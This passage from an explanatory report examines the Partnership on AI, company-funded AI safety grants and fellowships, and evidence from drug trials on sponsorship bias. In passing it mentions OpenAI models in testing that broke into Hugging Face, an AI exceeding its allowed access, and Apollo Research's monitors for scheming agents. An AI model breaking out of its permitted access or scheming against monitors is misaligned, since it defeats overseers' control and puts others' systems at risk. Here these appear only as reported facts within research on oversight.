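In November 2020 the partnership introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Sean McGregor, who announced it, argued that developers could avoid repeating past failures only if they knew about them. A separate non-profit took over the database in 2022.

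The partnership's AI incident database is probably its clearest contribution to safety research, because researchers anywhere can use it without joining or paying. Most entries rely on news reports, so a rise in recorded incidents may partly reflect more interest from journalists. The database is still useful for learning how systems fail, which doesn't require a complete count.

In its early years the partnership also did its own technical safety research. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, both on its staff in 2019, built SafeLife, a simulated world for testing whether an AI system damages its surroundings while pursuing a goal. For example, a system might earn points for building a pattern and lose points for destroying others along the way. The problem is similar to the robot vacuum cleaner problem in the 2015 research priorities.

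By 2024 the partnership seems to have moved away from such work. ProPublica's list of its best-paid staff for that year includes a head of AI safety, but nobody with the title of research scientist. Most of the others worked on policy, media, labor, inclusion or running the organisation.

### Resignations and complaints of company control

Access Now, a digital rights advocacy group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. In its letter, it said that civil society's role was shrinking, and that the partnership had neither changed member companies' attitudes nor got them to consult civil society groups systematically. Access Now also disagreed with the partnership's approach to ethics and risk. It wanted an outright ban on technologies it considered incompatible with human rights, such as facial recognition used for mass surveillance.

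Some members sold facial recognition, so the disagreement over a ban would have been hard to settle in any body that needs companies' cooperation. Such a body can often get its members to agree on safeguards, but it is unlikely to recommend that they stop selling a product. Groups that want a ban will usually do better to campaign for a law.

The complaint that the partnership had not changed companies' behavior was more serious, since changing it is the main reason for civil society groups to take part. The case studies of synthetic media and OpenAI's commitment on data workers came later and are some evidence that companies now change particular practices, but they don't show that companies regularly consult civil society groups about important decisions.

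The Partnership on AI relies mainly on its funding rules to answer the charge that companies control it. It says its main corporate contributions go to general operations, so no company can pay for a project it likes or attach conditions to the money. For example, the partnership's *Funding Disclosure* for one study names Apple as a contributor but states that the partnership paid for the whole study itself.

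This rule protects individual projects reasonably well but does less to protect the choice of projects, because staff know which companies pay their salaries and that a company can stop contributing. Even without a threat, staff choosing between a study of newsroom tools and one of misconduct by a founding company can see which would cause trouble.

The rule also applies only to "primary" corporate funding, which allows exceptions. In December 2024 the partnership and Microsoft launched a fund for a new group of AI experts, according to the Partnership on AI's *Workstream*. A contribution to that fund has a stated purpose, so it does not appear to be general support.

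Companies have left too. Baidu joined in October 2018 as the first Chinese member and left in 2020. Relations between the United States and China were deteriorating, but the yearly financial contribution that every member company must make may also have played a part. Baidu's departure left the partnership without any large Chinese AI developer, which makes it a poor place to agree on norms for the whole industry. McKinsey, Samsung and the AI company Inflection were partners in 2023 but were no longer listed a year later.

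### The safety programme in 2026

The Partnership on AI had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024 and announced ten more in October 2025. Its newest list of partners includes South Korea's AI Safety Institute and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. That October it also set up the SAIGE Council, a panel of outside experts meant to support its independence, and in December it named the first members of a European committee. In February 2026 it was preparing a forum on AI governance with the bank JPMorganChase. Much of its recent work is for companies that use AI rather than those that develop it.

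AI safety remains one of the Partnership on AI's areas of work, alongside labor, inclusion, public policy and the effect of AI on human connection. But the Partnership organised its annual report on 2025 under human flourishing, inclusivity and trust, and global policy, with no separate heading for safety, although the two previous reports each had one. The progress report on foundation models, its work closest to frontier safety that year, appeared under policy.

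The Partnership on AI's accounts don't show how much its safety programme costs, because they list all $6.4 million of its 2024 programme spending as a single item covering five subjects. An even split would give safety-critical AI about $1.3 million. Under the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, much of the work on fairness and misleading media would also count, and the figure could be several times higher, though still too small to pay for a large research programme.

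Some members of the Partnership on AI have since founded another joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, for safety work on the most advanced models. The partnership may therefore have less reason than in 2016 to become a technical research organisation.

### A forum with a research aim

In 2016 the founders promised research, best practices and better public understanding. The partnership has produced a good deal of guidance on best practices, and it has brought companies into discussions with journalists, unions, universities and human rights groups that would not often meet them otherwise. It has spent about $52 million over eight years, which is cheap if the guidance improves the behavior of companies with billions of users. Its own research has been narrower and mostly about AI's effects on society.

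Counting corporate contributions to the partnership as safety research spending would be a mistake, because most of the money pays for people who organise discussions and write recommendations. Those discussions and recommendations can be worth more than another research paper, for instance if they persuade a company to test its models properly, but the cost of the tests would appear in that company's budget.

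The partnership could influence research budgets without awarding grants. Supporters of its media framework agreed to report on their own practices, and the partnership could ask AI developers to make a similar commitment to publish their safety spending, using an agreed definition. Collecting the figures would cost little. It would be harder to persuade companies to disclose figures that might embarrass them, since these companies fund the partnership and can leave at any time.

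## Company grants to outside researchers and the question of influence

The Partnership on AI has awarded few grants, but its members fund outside safety research in other ways. Companies contribute to pooled funds, share the cost of public programmes, run their own grant competitions and give researchers free use of their models. The amounts are small compared with what donors now give, but they raise a harder question about independence, because a company that funds research on AI risk is often funding a study of its own products.

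### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and that October they announced a fund for researchers outside the companies. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two American foundations, Packard and McGovern, as the other contributors. Together the eight promised more than $10 million. The announcement gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of this is company money.

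The companies had Meridian, a non-profit, run the fund. In the first round, in April 2024, the fund invited particular researchers to develop new ways of testing frontier models and promised to publish their results on a public website, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Grantees could study only models that companies had already deployed, which excludes much of what people now worry about. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing.

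Open competitions followed at the end of 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity planned to fund eight to ten projects at $350,000 to $600,000 each. A second call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, had a limit of $500,000. Projects could last a year at most. In both calls the fund said it was independent of its funders and promised that criticism of them would not disqualify an applicant. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy and could read the grant agreement before applying. Reviewers would also give credit for plans to get feedback from other researchers and to release the results under an open licence unless that would be dangerous.

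More than 100 teams applied for grants, and 11 won a total of just over $5 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* in December 2025. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming in an AI agent's outward behavior. A University of Toronto team is studying whether groups of AI agents can use sanctions to keep each other in line. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. Only four of the winners are universities, and the rest are non-profits and small companies.

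By then Meridian had announced, in June 2025, that it was closing, and the Forum had taken over the fund. The four companies' joint body now manages money meant for independent research on them. The Forum mentions a "rigorous review process" for the second round but does not name the reviewers or say how much of the selection Meridian had finished. The change may not have affected the awards, but an applicant who wants to criticise the companies has less reason to trust the process than in 2024.

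The fund also seems to be winding down. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems, and the page lists no new open call. The whole fund was tiny by the companies' standards, at about 1/900 of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026.

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Amazon had less control over the Fairness in AI programme, which it began with the NSF in 2019. Amazon and the NSF each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The programme funded research on making AI systems fair, explainable and accountable, which counts as safety research only under a broad definition.

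COSSA's *NSF Announces Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Amazon* reported to American social science associations that Amazon had no part in choosing the grant winners. NSF set project budgets at $600,000 to $1 million for the 2021 competition. It announced another group of recipients in 2022 and now lists the programme as archived.

NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that its list of awards shows only the agency's contribution, so Amazon's share does not appear. If the two paid equally for a $1 million project, the list would show $500,000, and someone checking the amounts for corporate funding could easily miss Amazon's half.

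Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, objected to the programme in *Nature* in 2019. He calculated that it cost 0.03 percent of what Amazon had spent on research and development the year before. He thought the NSF was lending the company its reputation for very little money and weakening public research as a counterweight to industry. The timing supported his objection. That January, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had reported that Amazon's face-analysis software misidentified the gender of 31 percent of the darker-skinned women in their test, and Amazon was disputing their methods. A company in that position can benefit from being seen to fund fairness research even if it has no say in who gets the money.

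### OpenAI's own grants

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI kept the choice of projects for itself. Laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. OpenAI wanted newcomers, so it required no experience in alignment. It promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

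*Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (University of Oxford, 2024) reports that fewer than 2 percent of applicants for the OpenAI grants succeeded. If the average grant was $200,000, there were 50 winners and more than 2,500 applicants. The Oxford grant pays for a doctoral student's research on how language models reason internally. A result on that subject seems unlikely to embarrass OpenAI, although the company's announcement contained no terms on who controls publication.

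The reliability of company support was a more practical problem. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, six months before Oxford announced its grant. Grantees probably kept their money, but a doctorate takes several years. The people at OpenAI who had wanted this research and might have used it had left or moved to other teams.

OpenAI's 2026 grants focused more on AI's effects on society. In August it gave $1 million to 14 projects on economic and social disruption, an average of about $71,000 each. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists recipients from across American politics, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute. Think tanks advise lawmakers, so these small grants could matter more to OpenAI's business than a much larger grant for interpretability.

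In September OpenAI offered $5 million for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. One criterion was "independence and credibility", meaning that projects should produce trustworthy findings whether or not they are good for AI companies. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical blog post, points out that OpenAI had started releasing ChatGPT for Teens three weeks before applications opened. The research therefore can't inform the decision to release the product, but it could still lead OpenAI to change the product, and some effects only show up once many teenagers use it.

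### Fellowships and free access to models

A fellowship involves the company more closely than a grant. In December 2024, Anthropic announced one for 10 to 15 people, who would spend six months on safety research with a stipend of $2,100 a week and money for compute. The fellows were not employees, but Anthropic selected them, and its researchers proposed projects and supervised the work, with the aim of publishing a paper. This lets the company see results as they come in. The fellowship is a good way to train researchers, and Anthropic can hire the best of them afterwards, but someone who hopes for a job there is unlikely to choose a project that criticizes the company.

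Free access to models gives researchers much more freedom to choose their own questions. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* that OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers in July 2026 and would start with 10,000 participants. If each account would otherwise cost $200 a month, the access is worth $24 million a year at list price, more than twice the Fast Grants, though it would cost OpenAI much less. Most participants will presumably use the models as tools for research on other subjects, so none of the $24 million should be included in a safety total unless it is known what they study.

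A company can also withdraw access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Facebook said their tool broke its privacy rules, while the researchers said the volunteers who installed it had consented. In 2024 hundreds of AI researchers signed an open letter asking developers for a "safe harbor", a promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith for dangerous flaws.

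| Route | Size | Who chooses the projects | Company's position on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Fund run by Meridian, then by the Frontier Model Forum | Fund favors open release unless it would be dangerous |
| Fairness in AI | Up to $20 million, half from Amazon | NSF | Researchers publish under ordinary NSF rules |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | OpenAI | No terms in the announcement |
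| Anthropic's fellowship | 10 to 15 people at first | Anthropic and the fellows | Supervisors see the work as it develops |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | 10,000 people at first | The researchers | OpenAI runs the service they depend on |

### How many researchers have company ties

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla tried to measure how common company funding is by searching the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could determine the funding of 83, of whom 48 (58 percent) had received a grant, fellowship or similar support from one of 14 large technology companies. The share among all 135 could be anywhere from 36 to 74 percent, depending on how many of the other 52 had taken company money. In a smaller group who worked on AI ethics, 32 of 33 had some financial tie, counting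 things like internships and joint appointments.

The paper's title refers to tobacco. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to cancer, American cigarette companies set up a committee to pay for university research on smoking and health. Much of the money went to research that had little to do with smoking. The Abdallas argue that technology companies use funding for similar purposes: to look responsible, to influence universities and their events, to steer the questions that scientists ask, and to find academics who will support them in public.

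The comparison helps because the tobacco companies could pay competent scientists to do honest research on other causes of disease, without needing to falsify anything. But the companies were trying to hide a danger that the evidence already showed, which historians know from internal documents released in lawsuits. The Abdallas have no such documents for AI companies. Their count shows that many academics have a possible conflict of interest, but not that any of them changed a conclusion.

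Outside researchers can depend on companies for more than money. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, published in *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's share of the inputs and outputs of AI research. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Companies also had a co-author on 38 percent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020, up from 22 percent in 2000. A safety researcher with a purely public grant may therefore still have to study a company's model under conditions the company sets.

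In 2025 Max Gnewuch and colleagues examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to over 11 percent in 2020. Of the industry-funded papers, 12 percent were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding, and industry-funded papers increasingly cited one another. Companies may pick strong researchers, so the citations don't show that the funding made the work better, but they do suggest that a company can influence a field by paying for a fairly small part of it.

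The best evidence on whether industry ties influence researchers' choice of topic comes from a neighboring field, social media research. In 2026 Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that about half the papers on social media in leading scientific journals had authors with ties to the industry, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Researchers with such ties paid less attention to the effects of the platforms' own design. Similarly, Strauss and colleagues found that few of AI companies' papers were about harm from products in use. The social media finding is a correlation, however, and scientists who are less worried about platform design may be more willing to work with the platforms.

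### What sponsorship did in drug trials

The best measurements of how company money affects research conclusions come from medicine, as no comparable study exists for AI safety research. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed the medical evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an international network that assesses such evidence. They combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies.

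They expressed the difference as a risk ratio:

*RR* = (share of sponsored studies with a favorable result) / (share of other studies with a favorable result).

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that a treatment worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. If 50 independent studies reached a favorable conclusion, 67 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often.

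Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard quality checks, such as how they assigned patients to groups, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A careful reader of a single sponsored study might therefore find nothing wrong with it.

Sponsored trials may favor the sponsor's drug partly because companies test drugs that are more likely to work, but that can't be the whole reason. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another, and the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90 percent of the sponsored ones. The same drug did better when its maker paid for the trial than when a rival did. A sponsor can get this result by giving the rival drug at a poor dose or by choosing a measure on which its own drug does well.

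Sponsors can also leave disappointing studies unpublished. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues examined how journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with American regulators. Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulators considered positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were reported as not positive.

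The 27 percent difference is not an estimate for AI safety. A drug company usually pays for a trial of its own product, often designs the trial, and may earn or lose billions of dollars depending on the result. An interpretability grant does not fund a pass-or-fail test of a product. Many safety studies also test several companies' models, and anyone with access to the same models can repeat some of these studies.

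Turner could find the missing medical trials because companies had to register them before they began, but nobody keeps a comparable register of AI safety experiments. If a company funded ten safety tests and published three, there would be no public record of the other seven. And if company money mainly affects which questions researchers ask, comparing answers to the same question would not reveal that effect.

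Company-funded research most resembles drug trials when a developer pays for a comparison of its own model with others. If OpenAI funded a test of its model against Anthropic's, it could gain from the choice of prompts much as a drug company gains from the choice of dose. Funders and readers should be more suspicious of such comparisons than of a company-funded method that others can try themselves.

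### What company money makes possible

Defenders of company funding reply that some research would be worse, or impossible, without it. Universities can't train frontier models or see what millions of users do with them, and a method that works only on a small academic model may be of no use to anyone. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* defends the agency's partnership with Amazon on similar grounds, arguing that companies can quickly apply the results if researchers frame their questions around real data and systems.

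Companies have also funded research with unflattering results. With support from the AI Safety Fund, the non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical knowledge about viruses. It has 322 questions, many with photographs, about problems that come up in laboratory work, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio and its partners reported in 2025 that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1 percent on average on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. Although this result could be seen as advertising the model's abilities, it also gave regulators evidence that a public chatbot could help people with dangerous laboratory work. It would be odd for OpenAI to pay for such evidence if it wanted only reassuring results.

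The Forum and Sentinel Bio, another non-profit, also paid for an experiment whose result was more convenient for AI companies. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work through a series of biological procedures, either with AI or with only the internet. They reported in February 2026 that four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on several individual steps. With only nine successes, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and the models dated from mid-2025.

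This result is good news for the companies, but it would be unfair to dismiss it for that reason, because random assignment made it hard to bias the comparison in either direction. The funding is a reason to check who chose the tasks and models, and whether the researchers published everything they measured. If those checks find no problems, a critic needs an argument about the experiment itself.

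The argument about access is a weaker defence of grants. Researchers need a company's models and perhaps its chips, but the company could give every qualified researcher the same access to its models and let someone else choose and pay for the projects.

### Safeguards

The most obvious protection is to let an outside body choose the projects, as Amazon did. This stops a company from rejecting its critics, but it does less to limit the company's influence over the subject of the research. If a company and an agency agree on a programme about fairness, reviewers can pick the best fairness projects but can't fund one on working conditions in the company's warehouses. To protect the choice of topic as well, the company would have to contribute before anyone had decided what the programme was about.

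Publication rights are just as important, and researchers often give them up. In 2006, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated drug trials and found that 40 restricted what the investigators could publish. In half of the 44, the company owned the data, had the right to approve the paper, or both. None of the published papers mentioned these limits. A grant agreement for safety research could give the company a short period, perhaps 30 days, to point out factual errors or security problems, but no power to stop publication after that.

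Some delays are still sensible, because a paper that explains how to get around a model's safeguards could help criminals before the developer has fixed the problem. The Forum let independent experts on biosafety and national security decide when to release the results of the laboratory experiment on novices. That is much better than leaving the decision to the companies, whose security concerns and commercial interests would be hard to tell apart. It would be better still if such a board had a deadline and had to announce when it was withholding something.

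OpenAI accepted fairly strong terms in November 2026, when it promised $2 million to an international research network on AI and children. *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* commits the company to a charter under which researchers control their own conclusions and publish their findings, including negative or inconclusive ones. The money will help develop shared ways of measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. Publishing negative results addresses the problem Turner found in medicine. The announcement does not explain who will choose the research teams or whether they will get data on how children use ChatGPT. Without that data, researchers could be unable to answer the most important questions, even with full freedom to publish.

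The outside academics who worked with Meta on studies of the 2020 American election took no money from the company and had the final word on their papers, but Meta's employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, praised the studies as rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". In 2024 another group pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its news feed during part of the experiment, which may have made its normal algorithm look less harmful than it was. Control over the papers couldn't have prevented this, because the researchers also needed to know what Meta was changing while they worked.

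Pooled funds reduce the power of any single company. If four companies each pay a quarter and one withdraws because it dislikes a finding, the fund keeps most of its money. This protects a study showing that one company's model is less safe than the others, since the three rivals may welcome the result. Pooling offers much less protection when the companies share an interest. A finding that all frontier models need expensive new safeguards would cost every contributor money, and the AI Safety Fund's four companies could all prefer to pay for something else.

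With public co-funding, a government can keep a programme going if the companies lose interest. In the UK's Alignment Project, to which OpenAI contributed, the UK AI Security Institute also ran the selection. But the project's standard agreement, from the British government department DSIT, applies only to grants the department pays for itself, and its partners may offer different terms. A researcher would have to read the contract to know what a company could see or delay, and readers of the paper would not know unless the researcher disclosed it.

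A funder can also let researchers turn down one company's money without losing their chance of a grant. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* describes a joint call with Google.org, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. Anyone who takes money from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, must release code under an open licence within three months of writing it. Applicants unwilling to do so can still get money from the other funders. Google.org's condition favors openness, but the option to decline one company's money would also protect researchers from a condition that restricted it.

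Even with all of these safeguards, researchers still want the next grant. Someone whose laboratory depends on a company may avoid offending it even if the contract is perfect, and companies that give voluntarily can stop. Italy removed this pressure in drug research by making the payments compulsory. Since 2005, drug companies there have had to pay into a public fund 5 percent of what they spend promoting medicines to doctors. The national medicines agency uses part of the money for independent studies, including ones that no company would want to sponsor. A tax on AI chips could pay for safety research in much the same way.
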